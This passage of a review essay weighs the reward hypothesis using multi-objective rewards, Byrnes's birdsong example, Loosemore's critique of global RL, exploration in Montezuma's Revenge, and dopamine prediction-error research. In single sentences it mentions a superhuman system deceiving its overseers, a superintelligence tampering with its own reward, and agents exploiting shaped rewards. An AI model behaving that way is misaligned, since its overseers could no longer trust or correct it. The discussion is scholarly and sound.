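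Vamplew and colleagues also expect priorities to change. Suppose a self-driving car learns from one number that combines travel time, energy use and risk of harm. If its owners later decide that energy matters twice as much, the car has to learn again, because the old totals do not show how much of each came from energy. A car that had learned about the three separately could reweight them and change its driving almost immediately.

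Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate rewards improve safety by making decisions easier to check. After an accident, engineers could see what trade-off the system made and what it would have done under a different one. The system could also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and ask a person to decide. Their example is a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. These are good reasons for keeping the rewards separate, but people would still have to choose the trade-offs, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers anyway.

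Silver and colleagues had already replied that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues underrate this reply when it comes to conflicting needs. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, criticize the reward hypothesis but agree that having many drives does not refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number even if their weights change, as long as the state includes whatever changes them. For example, the reward for eating can depend on how hungry the animal is.

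The reply fails when the right trade-off is not a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as several separate rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards also does so. Suppose three driving policies have these scores:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Crawling | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

Someone who judges each policy by its worse score will choose the moderate one, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, the reckless and crawling policies each score 5 and the moderate one scores 4. Any other weights that add up to 1 raise either the reckless or the crawling policy above 5 and leave the moderate one at 4. A car that chose at random between reckless and crawling would average 5 on both measures, but every trip would be either dangerous or far too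 slow.

Strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, are not weighted sums either, though in practice a very large weight on safety will often pick out the same best policy. Limits are harder to imitate with a single reward. The delivery company does best by choosing fast and careful equally often, which gives 80,000 deliveries and exactly one expected accident. Whatever the penalty for accidents, either always choosing fast or always choosing careful scores at least as well as this mixture, so no single reward makes the mixture the only best choice. Hamidi and Deacon think many biological drives work like this, because body temperature and similar quantities have lethal limits. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survivable limit might do best by foraging only half the time.

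*The Reward Hypothesis is False* presents multiple objectives, caution about risk and goals about what the agent could do as counterexamples to the hypothesis. They disprove it if rewards must be Markov in the state as given and a goal must rank every policy. If a goal only has to pick out one fixed policy, a suitable reward always exists, such as 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But a designer would already have to know the policy to write that reward. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

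### Birdsong and separate signals

Even when one reward expresses a goal, it may not be a good signal for training every part of the learner. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues this in a 2021 essay titled *Reward Is Not Enough*, the same title as Glukhov's. He asks the reader to design the brain of a bird that must learn to sing and must also divide its time between practising and foraging. An inborn mechanism judges how good the bird's song is.

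Suppose a young bird is learning to sing, and its reward for practising is the quality of its song. If it sings at 2 out of 10, practice earns a reward of 2 while foraging earns 5, so the bird forages and remains a bad singer. If the reward is instead 10 minus the quality, practice earns 8 and the bird keeps practising, but the part of its brain that controls the song learns to sing badly. Rewarding improvement does not work either, because a bird that improves slowly would get almost no reward for practising, although it should continue. Rewarding the aim of singing well would require the brain to have that concept and some inborn mechanism to locate it.

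Byrnes proposes using two reward signals. The circuit that controls the song gets more reward for a better song, and the circuit that chooses activities gets more reward for practising when the song is poor. He cites research by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that the same solution evolved in nature.

In another of his examples, a man camping in the Australian outback hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If a single negative signal adjusted his whole brain, he might learn not to camp there, which could be useful. But he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognising spiders. So the parts of the brain that perceive the world need to learn from something other than how pleasant the result was.

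A reward for surviving offspring could express the bird's goal, so the goal is no problem for the reward hypothesis. An ideal learner would work out from that reward that bad singers should practise, but a real bird does not live long enough to learn to sing from it. Byrnes expects the reply that a brain with several signals is still doing RL, only in a more sophisticated way. He accepts that use of the term but doubts that it is what *Reward is enough* meant. If it is, much of the work is deciding which circuit gets which signal, and in birds evolution did this before the learning began. Hamidi and Deacon cite experiments with artificial agents that support Byrnes's design. Agents built from several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with one overall reward.

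### Expressing a goal and learning to reach it

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that RL is a good candidate for a general science of intelligent agents, but that three assumptions hold it back. Researchers have standard models of environments but no standard model of an agent. They treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They also assume that every goal amounts to maximising a reward. The paper recommends abandoning the first two assumptions and treating the third with more care. Sutton has made a similar complaint about treating learning as something that stops, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

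A major concern about the reward hypothesis is that it assumes completeness, meaning that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equally good. Someone may be unable to say whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast, worse or exactly as good, or how much justice is worth in units of happiness. Writing a reward function requires settling such comparisons. An agent that must act will choose something anyway, but its choice may not reflect a considered ranking, and a designer who writes a reward function may invent a ranking without noticing.

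Hamidi and Deacon apply the same idea to evolution. They argue that no single reward can represent the ultimate goal of living things, which is to persist, because grass and grasshoppers survive in different niches and neither is the better solution. This argument is less convincing than their one about lethal limits. A grasshopper has to choose only between its own possible futures, and those may well be comparable even if being a grasshopper and being grass are not.

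In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences and preferences to what the sentences mean. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. They list alternatives to the standard Markov reward, including logical formulas about time and short programs that compute rewards. Many of these can express more goals, but Markov rewards remain popular partly because they suit dynamic programming, an efficient way to calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. Strict priorities, for example, can express more goals but do not suit dynamic programming.

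Two rewards that express the same goal can also differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes slower days, she can collect the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. A theorem from 1999 gives the form that such extra rewards must take to guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. Without discounting, each one must equal the change in some score assigned to the state, so that a slow day loses as much reward as the recovery gains.

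A reward both defines the task and guides the learner towards it. In their 2021 impossibility proofs, Abel and colleagues deliberately considered only whether a reward can define the task. They also ran one learning experiment, in which an agent had to cross a small grid without slipping into a fire. Their algorithm built a reward from two very cautious policies, and Q-learning with that reward quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, Q-learning settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward contained much more information about the desired behaviour, so its advantage is weak evidence of what an agent could discover alone.

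Other goals are easy to express as a reward but very hard to learn. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on complex tasks. It argues that nobody knows how to break a value function into reusable parts well enough to solve a game as large as Zelda when rewards are rare, even with a perfect description of the game. It proposes planning with skills that carry predictions about which goals and constraints they will satisfy. But the difficulty it describes, like that of proving a hard theorem, is in earning the reward rather than writing it.

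## Whether trial and error can find complex behaviour without other machinery

An agent learns nothing from a reward until it earns some, however well the reward expresses the goal. If earning it takes long and complicated behaviour, trial and error may never produce that behaviour. Around 2016, the cognitive psychologist Richard Loosemore used this difficulty to argue against RL in general in an online essay, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* He overstated the case, and his most colourful prediction now looks wrong. But the field is still divided over the question he and his commenters debated, of how much of an RL system's success comes from the reward and how much from everything built around it.

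### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore accepts that RL works in small parts of a system, where the reward is clear and the possible behaviours are short and few, and he thinks people have such local mechanisms. But he denies that RL can be "global", meaning that it controls a whole mind. He was attacking AI safety scenarios in which a superintelligent machine tampers with its own reward, because he thought nobody could build such a machine. Several commenters replied that the case for AI risk does not depend on RL, but that is a separate dispute from whether RL can scale.

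Loosemore starts with a rat in a cage with a lever. The rat presses the lever by chance, food arrives, and a connection in its brain gets stronger. The rat does no planning, which Loosemore regards as essential to the theory. If the rat had analysed its situation, that analysis would explain its behaviour instead of the reinforcement.

He then applies this mechanism to people. A student works hard at college for years on little money, and a decade after starting has a good job and has paid off the loan. Reinforcement could explain the choice of college only if the student had already tried college, received the job as a reward, and somehow connected it with decisions made ten years earlier. Few people go through this twice, and making that connection would be an extreme case of credit assignment.

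In Loosemore's other case, a student in a library needs L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus, to solve an equation. The student could also sing on the table, drive home for a sandwich or invite the librarian to lunch. Loosemore puts the number of possible actions in the quintillions. If the student has never solved this exact equation, no earlier reward can have strengthened the right action.

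Behaviourists answered such cases by adding machinery, such as a memory of past actions that a person could scan later to strengthen some connections. Loosemore thinks these additions eventually explained all of the behaviour, although none of them worked by reinforcement. Reward became one parameter among thousands, and psychologists stopped mentioning it. He expects the same in AI, where he says RL systems either stay simple or succeed because of their other parts.

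Both cases are convincing against a learner that knows nothing and links situations directly to actions. They are weaker against a learner that has a model of the world or can generalise. With a model, it can predict that a degree leads to a job without having tried it, and by generalising, it can treat a new equation like similar ones it has solved. Much of the argument in the comments was about whether these abilities are part of RL or are the extra machinery Loosemore had in mind.

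### The history he relies on

Loosemore says that psychologists spent three decades trying to make RL work as a theory of human thought and got nothing. He means Skinner's programme. According to Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Skinner hoped to predict what people say from their present surroundings and their history of reinforcement. Skinner thought the speaker's contribution was trivial, and that principles learned from rats pressing bars would extend to people without serious modification.

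Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" has a clear meaning in the rat's box but not outside it. Skinner allowed that a writer could be reinforced by readers centuries later, and a person by something merely imagined. When the term is used this loosely, "X is reinforced by Y" means only that X wants or likes Y. Loosemore's college case supports the same objection, because a theory that lets a reward act across any gap in time does not explain how the reward does so.

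Chomsky also drew on animal experiments. In a classic one by Blodgett, rats explored a maze without any reward. When food later appeared in it, their errors dropped sharply compared with those of rats that had not explored it. Psychologists call this latent learning. Edward Tolman, who worked on similar experiments, argued that rats form a map of the maze and use it once they have a reason to. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes another example, in which rats learned about salt before they needed it. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either water or salty water. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats trained with salty water pressed more than the others, even though the lever no longer delivered anything.

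These experiments are a serious problem for any theory in which all learning comes from reward, but Loosemore's account of what followed is one-sided. He treats behaviourism as a single crude doctrine. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, calls this common and complains that introductory textbooks present only behaviourism's most extreme positions. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 such textbooks and found recurring errors, including the claims that latent learning proves beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement and that Skinner explained behaviour by links between stimulus and response, which is roughly how Loosemore's rat works. Tolman himself does not fit the story of a clean break with behaviourism. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes the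 usual view that Tolman's 1948 paper on maps renounced it.

Roediger (2004), in *What Happened to Behaviorism*, credits behaviourism with effective treatments for phobias and with the best available therapy for autistic children. He is a cognitive psychologist, so he had no obvious stake in defending it. He thinks new experiments on memory and attention did more to displace behaviourism than Chomsky's review did. He also notes that the main theory in the neurobiology of learning is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which grew out of research on conditioning. In that model, an animal learns in proportion to the gap between the outcome it expected and the one it got. This gap is much like the reward prediction error in RL.

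Loosemore's biggest omission is that Tolman's maps became part of RL. Dolan and Dayan trace the distinction between model-based and model-free learning back to the maze experiments. In one study, people learned that two actions produced different foods, then ate one food until they wanted no more. They immediately chose the action for that food less often, as a model-based learner would. In another study, people who had practised for much longer kept performing the action for a food they no longer wanted, as a model-free learner would. Psychologists were using RL to explain human choices well before Loosemore called it irrelevant to human cognition. He could fairly answer that the map is still an addition to the original theory, and that the rats built it without any reward.

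### The size of the search

Suppose an agent chooses among 10 actions at each step, and only one sequence of 20 actions earns a reward. An agent choosing at random has a 1 in 10^20 chance of success on each try. At a million tries per second, it would need about three million years on average, and each step added to the sequence would multiply that time by ten.

Researchers have studied the problem in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach the first key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. If the five parts were equally hard, a 1 in 14 chance of completing each would produce those odds. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement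 Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, a DeepMind program that combines Q-learning with a neural network, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

A value function does not help an agent solve the 20-step puzzle for the first time, because every TD error is 0 until a reward arrives. After that first success, simple Q-learning raises only the value of the last action. To raise the value of the action before it, the agent would have to reach the last step again, which takes about 10^19 random tries. An agent that stores its experience can instead replay the successful try backwards and raise the values of all 20 actions. A value function can therefore save an agent from repeating a search, but the agent needs something else to succeed the first time.

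The other remedies shrink the search. The table shows some of them applied to the same puzzle, assuming that a wrong action ends the attempt and that the agent remembers what it has learned.

| What the agent has | Tries needed | Where the help comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 10^20 | Nowhere |
| A small reward for each correct action | At most 200 | Someone who can recognise partial progress |
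| One demonstration, and the ability to start partway through it | At most 200 | Someone who has solved the puzzle, and a simulator |
| Ten five-step skills, including the ones it needs | About 10,000 | Earlier learning |
| A policy that already picks the right action 80% of the time | About 90 | Earlier learning |

### What each remedy contributes

Extra rewards for partial progress, called shaped rewards, turn one search over 20 steps into 20 single-step searches. They work best when the designer already knows roughly what the solution looks like. If the designer is wrong, the agent may collect the extra rewards and ignore the goal. For example, a runner rewarded each time she gets faster might keep slowing down so that she can improve again.

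Salimans and Chen trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge using a recorded demonstration. The agent began each attempt from a point in the recording, at first just in front of the key, where one jump was enough to get it. When at least 20% of the copies in training matched the demonstrator's score, the starting point moved back. In a toy problem with two actions per step, this reduced the learning time from roughly 2^N steps to a number proportional to N². On Montezuma's Revenge the agent scored 74,500, beating the demonstration's 71,500 by picking up more diamonds. At one point it also departed from the demonstration, using a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. RL therefore added something to the demonstration. But the agent's score fell to about 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its actions, and the method did much less well on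 two other Atari games. The method also depends on restarting from any chosen moment, which is possible in a simulator but not in real life.

An agent can sometimes make its own demonstrations. *Go-Explore* (2019) presents a system that groups similar screens together, remembers how it reached each group, and returns to promising ones to explore further. It trains a policy that can cope with randomness only after it has found a good route. On Montezuma's Revenge it did this without game-specific knowledge in its description of the screens, and it discovered a little-known bug. This is good evidence that a person does not always have to supply the solution. However, the exploration phase ran in a version of the game in which the same actions always had the same results. The training phase was also unreliable when it had only one route to learn from, succeeding in 40% of attempts on the first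 level. With ten routes, all five runs succeeded.

Curiosity can be built into the reward. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), the agent earns a bonus for seeing things that one of its networks predicts badly, which are usually new to it. The idea goes back to disputes over behaviourism, in which Chomsky cited monkeys that learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was looking out of a window for 30 seconds. He objected that a "curiosity drive" explained nothing if the only evidence for it was that the animal had learned. A programmer avoids this objection by defining the bonus before learning begins.

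Curiosity would help a lot in the 20-step puzzle if only correct actions led to new sights, but if wrong actions did too, the agent could explore those forever. The curious agent in Montezuma's Revenge had a milder version of this problem when it kept jumping back and forth over the moving skull.

Planning with a learned model replaces trials in the world with simulated ones. This reduces the consequences of mistakes, but 10^20 sequences are still too many to simulate. The planner of Maes and colleagues works despite this because it measures how far each imagined result is from the goal, so it can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Planning therefore needs a good model and some indication of progress.

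Generalisation, which lets an agent apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, would not help in the puzzle, because the right action at one step reveals nothing about the next. Many real tasks are easier. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examines 155 simulated environments to explain why RL with neural networks often succeeds despite exploring at random. It tends to succeed when the best action for an agent that will act randomly afterwards is also the best action for an expert. In a shooting game, for example, dodging a missile helps even if the player acts randomly from then on. A very simple algorithm based on this property found an optimal policy faster than DQN in more than half of the environments. The puzzle technically has the same property, but the right first action improves a random player's chances by only 1 in 10^19, far too little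 to detect. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the explanation to environments with chance events and finds that random exploration can work well when combined with generalisation.

Skills that last for many steps are perhaps the most promising remedy, if an agent can acquire them. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a network to predict the next action in recordings of agents visiting coloured locations in order. The recordings contained no rewards or destination labels, yet the network came to represent the current destination internally. A second network then learned, also without rewards, to steer the first towards one destination for many steps before switching to another. Finally, the researchers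 used RL to choose among these ways of steering the first network, instead of among individual movements. The system learned longer routes in unfamiliar orders, both in a grid and with a simulated four-legged robot. Standard RL applied to the same kind of pretrained network failed on these tasks.

### Whether any predictor counts as RL

One commenter on Loosemore's essay described RL as a simple loop, in which an agent predicts which action will lead to the most reward and takes it. The commenter said that any method of prediction would do, including one that looks years ahead, and pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, used machine learning to avoid searching most lines of play. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, cited the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which defines RL by the problem, so any method that solves it counts as RL.

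This reply deals with the student cases. A person who can predict the effects of a degree does not need to try college many times, and a person who understands calculus does not consider singing on the table. But the reply defends RL only in the broadest sense, as a problem to be solved. An agent that could already predict the reward from every action would not need trial and error, so most of its intelligence would lie in the predictor. The difficult part is how the agent gets that predictor, and here the reply largely concedes Loosemore's point about machinery.

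But Loosemore draws too strong a conclusion from it when he argues that once the machinery is clever, basing the final decision on a single number is pointless and would waste that cleverness. The experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues is evidence against this. Their pretrained network could already steer towards each location, but it needed the reward to find the right order for a new task. Reward can also produce machinery. AlphaZero used wins and losses to learn the value function that guides its search, although its designers supplied the search method and the rules.

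A third commenter proposed that learning without reward builds a rich set of abstractions, and that a crude form of RL uses them to choose actions. On this view, RL is necessary for intelligent behaviour but not sufficient. The commenter supported this with the introspective observation that people are very good at perception and poor at planning, which is thin evidence. But the proposal fairly describes the system that Kobayashi and colleagues built years later, and it explains the remedies above better than either side's original position.

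### The forecast about computing power

Loosemore also claimed that the resources RL needs "explode exponentially" as tasks get harder. He wrote that balancing a stick takes a hobbyist's circuit board, while playing Go takes tens of thousands of processor cores. He predicted that an artificial rat able to get by in the real world would need more than all the computing power on Earth. Cooking a meal, he predicted, would need all the computing power in the local galactic cluster, and matching Winnie-the-Pooh would mean turning every molecule in the universe into a computer.

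He was partly joking and gave no calculation for the later entries, but he was serious about the exponential growth. In the search puzzle, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent must get right by luck. Cooking has many steps, but a cook who has watched other people, or can see that the onions are burning, has to get few of them right by luck.

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not fit the forecast well. The robot arms of Assran and colleagues could already pick up and place objects in unfamiliar laboratories. That is much simpler than cooking dinner, and the system used no reward, so it is better evidence about robots than about RL. Language-model agents are a better test, because developers train them partly with RL. Anthropic's models can now make another model's training code run many times faster. That task is much less shallow than hovering a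 helicopter, one of Loosemore's examples of how little RL could do, and it did not take a planet's worth of computers. Developers also apply the reward to the whole language model, which is hard to reconcile with his view that RL works only in small local circuits.

The part of Loosemore's argument about blind search has survived. Language-model agents start from pretraining on human text, and game-playing agents have simulators in which they can fail millions of times with little consequence. Without such help, long tasks with rare rewards are still hard. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal and Hfaiedh, 2026) still describes exploration in these tasks as a significant challenge. Its two-level system succeeded more often than an ordinary one-level version and covered the search area more efficiently. Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's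 company, plans to do without pretraining, so its agents will have to learn both their skills and how to judge their progress from their own experience. If this works outside simulators, little of Loosemore's argument will remain.

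## Dopamine as a reward-learning signal in the brain

The strongest biological evidence for RL is that some neurons appear to compute a TD error. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond and learn. They lie in the midbrain, mostly in the ventral tegmental area and the nearby substantia nigra. Their fibres run to the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that helps choose actions.

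Researchers had linked dopamine to reward before the TD theory existed. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine neurons electrically, often choosing this over food or sex. Rats given drugs that block dopamine's effects learn more slowly to press a bar for food. But these findings do not show whether dopamine represents pleasure, motivation or something used in learning.

### Three responses to juice

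*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate just when the juice was due.

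Each response matches the TD error, which is the reward plus the next value minus the current value. The table uses a value of 1 for the juice and no discounting.

| Event | Reward | Next value | Current value | TD error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Juice after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
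| No juice after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

The light produces a positive error even after training because nothing predicts the light. The dip is the most striking match because nothing happens at that moment except that the juice fails to arrive. In related experiments, trained neurons fired again if the juice came half a second early or late, a pattern that a pleasure signal would not show.

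Schultz and colleagues suggested that dopamine neurons broadcast one number across much of the brain, which could both correct predictions and strengthen successful actions. They also raised problems that researchers later argued about. Their model assumed a separate signal for every moment after the light, although almost nobody knew how the brain keeps time. The neurons mostly did not respond to unpleasant events, such as puffs of air. One number also cannot indicate what went well, so an animal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Byrnes has a similar worry about training a whole brain with one signal.

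### A circuit that computes the error

For decades researchers did not know how the brain could calculate such an error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra et al., 2025), a preprint from Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard, offers a likely answer. Natural rewards trigger learning throughout the brain, so the team replaced them with bursts of dopamine in one small area. They made the dopamine neurons of mice sensitive to light and placed an optical fibre in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. They set the light to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would. One odour came before the light on 75% of trials, and another never did.

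With training, dopamine began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the expected light did not come. It also rose less to light that the odour had predicted. The same three changes occurred in the monkeys, but here the odour response and the dip were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

The team also recorded the two main types of neuron in the area, which have different dopamine receptors, D1 and D2. Only the D1 neurons responded more and more to the odour that predicted the light. They did not respond to the dopamine release itself, so they behaved like a value estimate, which predicts a reward but does not register its arrival. Campbell and colleagues propose a loop in which dopamine strengthens the D1 neurons' response to a useful cue, and changes in their activity then drive the dopamine neurons.

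To test the second half of this loop, they stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice that had learned nothing about the odours. Dopamine jumped when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended. During long, steady stimulation, it settled slightly below its normal level. That detail matters because a signal for the rate of change would return to normal. If the value stays at V and no reward comes, the TD error is

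γV − V = −(1 − γ)V

With V at 1 and γ at 0.9, this is −0.1. Stronger stimulation pushed the steady level lower, as the formula predicts.

The circuit seems to produce this result by exciting the dopamine neurons quickly and inhibiting them a little later, so that it subtracts slightly older activity from current activity. The balance between the two effects sets γ, which the team estimated at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would be worth about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier study gave a similar figure and another gave about 0.9. If the balance differs between individuals, it might explain why some are more impatient than others, but nobody has tested this.

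The group also tested real rewards by training mice to expect water after an odour and then silencing the nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and much more to the water it predicted, but their response to unexpected water did not change. This is what should happen if the drug removes the prediction of water.

Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports other scientists' views of the work. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton called it beautiful, but said it is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth and where the error signals go. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham noted that the team had measured facial movements after odour training, and that a change in the mice's choices would be stronger evidence. The mice were also awake, so other brain areas could have contributed. Uchida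 does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine.

The study is good evidence that the brain contains a circuit able to compute a TD error. Untrained mice have this circuit, so the ability to do the calculation probably evolved, while the values it uses are learned from experience. But the circuit relies on other parts of the brain to recognise the odour and judge the water, so the study is stronger evidence that brains use RL than that RL is all they need.

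### Looking back for causes

The most developed rival to TD learning reverses the direction of learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an animal learns by searching its memory for the cause after something important happens, whereas in TD learning it predicts what will follow a cue. In this theory, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor", for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine signals that an event is important enough to be worth explaining.

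Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work, gives an everyday example in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. Someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant thinks back, blames the restaurant and avoids it in future. The brain can turn such a backward judgement into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

share of cues followed by reward = share of rewards preceded by the cue × (number of rewards ÷ number of cues)

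If a tone precedes 80% of rewards, and tones are twice as common as rewards, then 40% of tones are followed by a reward. An animal that learns by looking back from rewards in this way does not need to track the time since every cue that might matter.

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice in 11 tests for which the theories made different predictions. The mice behaved as ANCCR predicted in all of them.

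| Test | Prediction of standard TD models | Prediction of ANCCR, and result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice repeatedly get unexpected sugar water | Response to it falls slightly | Response rises |
| The wait since the last drop is longer | Smaller response | Larger response |
| A cue starts to predict sugar water | Dopamine response and licking develop together | Dopamine response develops well before licking |
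| The delay after the cue grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue shrinks | Little change |
| The old 3-second delay passes without a reward | Dip | No dip |
| Rewards stop | Response to the cue disappears | Response outlasts the licking |
| Extra rewards come without the cue | Response to the cue stays the same | Response falls |
| The cue comes again during the wait for a reward | Dip | Smaller rise |
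| The cue response develops | Response moves gradually back from reward to cue | No gradual movement |
| One cue predicts another, which predicts the reward | Response to the later cue develops first | Both develop together |
| Researchers suppress dopamine between the later cue and the reward | Mice do not learn | Mice learn |

The result with unexpected sugar water is especially hard to explain with TD learning, because a completely unpredicted reward should produce the largest error. The mice also licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar was good.

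Defenders of TD learning reply that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of it. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a reply from Uchida's lab in The Transmitter, also describes results that ANCCR has trouble explaining. In one experiment, mice ran towards a reward in virtual reality, and the researchers suddenly moved them nearer to it or further away. Dopamine briefly rose or fell, as a TD error would. Jeong and colleagues say their model reproduces this experiment, but Uchida's lab examined signals generated by the model's code and disagrees.

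The test with extra rewards shows why the dispute is hard to settle. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues kept the chance of water after an odour at 75% but raised the chance of water without the odour to 50%. Standard TD models predict no change in the dopamine response to the odour, because it is as reliable as before. But if water can arrive at any time, waiting has some value too, and the odour raises the animal's expectations by less. A TD model that includes the wait as a state therefore predicts a smaller response, and the experiment supports this kind of explanation. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that calculating an animal's prediction error requires knowing what the animal believes about the task. That is reasonable, but it gives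 theorists a lot of freedom, because nobody can observe those beliefs directly.

Namboodiri's group has since found a result that is harder to explain by changing the states. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues trained mice with a gap of either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. With the short gap, mice needed about 94 trials to learn that a tone predicted sugar water. With the long gap, they needed about 9, so both groups learned after roughly the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials with the long gap.

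A TD model can match these numbers if its learning rate is ten times higher for the long gap, but there is no reason in the theory for this difference. ANCCR predicts the pattern. The result is a problem for TD learning as an account of how much animals learn from each reward, although a TD error could still be one of the signals involved.

### Why dopamine ramps up

In some tasks, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Simple TD learning cannot explain a lasting ramp, because a large prediction error near the reward would raise the value of earlier places on the next run, shrinking the error until the ramp disappeared.

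In the virtual-reality experiment, dopamine responses tracked sudden changes in value. This is evidence against the idea that dopamine represents value itself, which increases as the reward gets closer.

A dual-process explanation from 2026 keeps the prediction error but gives the brain two estimates of value. The striatum slowly stores values through TD learning, while another system, probably in the frontal cortex, quickly calculates them from a map of the surroundings. The error compares a mixture of both estimates for the next place with only the stored value of the current place. If the stored values are still 0 and the map gives the next three places values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an equal mixture without discounting produces errors that ramp up from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4.

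As the stored values catch up, the dopamine ramp should fade. In mice running back and forth on a track, the ramps faded over many sessions and returned when the experimenters changed the rewards. The explanation also fits results from rats in a maze. After a reward at one location, their ramp was larger on the next visit even if they came by a different route, which suggests that they were using a map. So far the support comes from simulations of existing data. If the explanation is right, silencing the connection from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons should abolish the ramps, which would be a direct test.

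If this explanation is right, the dopamine system is not purely model-free, because a model of the world helps train its stored values. But ANCCR's supporters have their own evidence. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found dopamine ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trial itself. The dual-process explanation does not obviously predict this.

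### Errors about things other than reward

Dopamine neurons are also more varied than they seemed in 1997. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* (2024) describes how Daw expected the standard theory to explain recordings from mice in a virtual maze. Instead, some neurons responded to what the mice saw, and others to movement or cognitive parts of the task. Other researchers have found dopamine signals that respond to threats but not rewards, and that help mice avoid danger.

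Daw and his colleagues now propose that each dopamine neuron computes a reward prediction error from a limited set of inputs. One neuron might use mainly what the animal sees, and another how it moves. Together, the neurons would produce the full error. This explains why individual neurons differ while keeping the idea that they signal reward prediction errors.

Some dopamine signals seem to be errors in predicting actions rather than rewards. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) studied mice that had to respond differently to different sounds. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine reflected the difference between the action a mouse took and the action the circuit predicted. This error strengthened the link between a sound and the action the mouse repeatedly took in response, whether or not that action was valuable. Alongside a reward error,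 it helped turn a successful response into a stable habit, but it could not by itself teach the mouse which action earned a reward.

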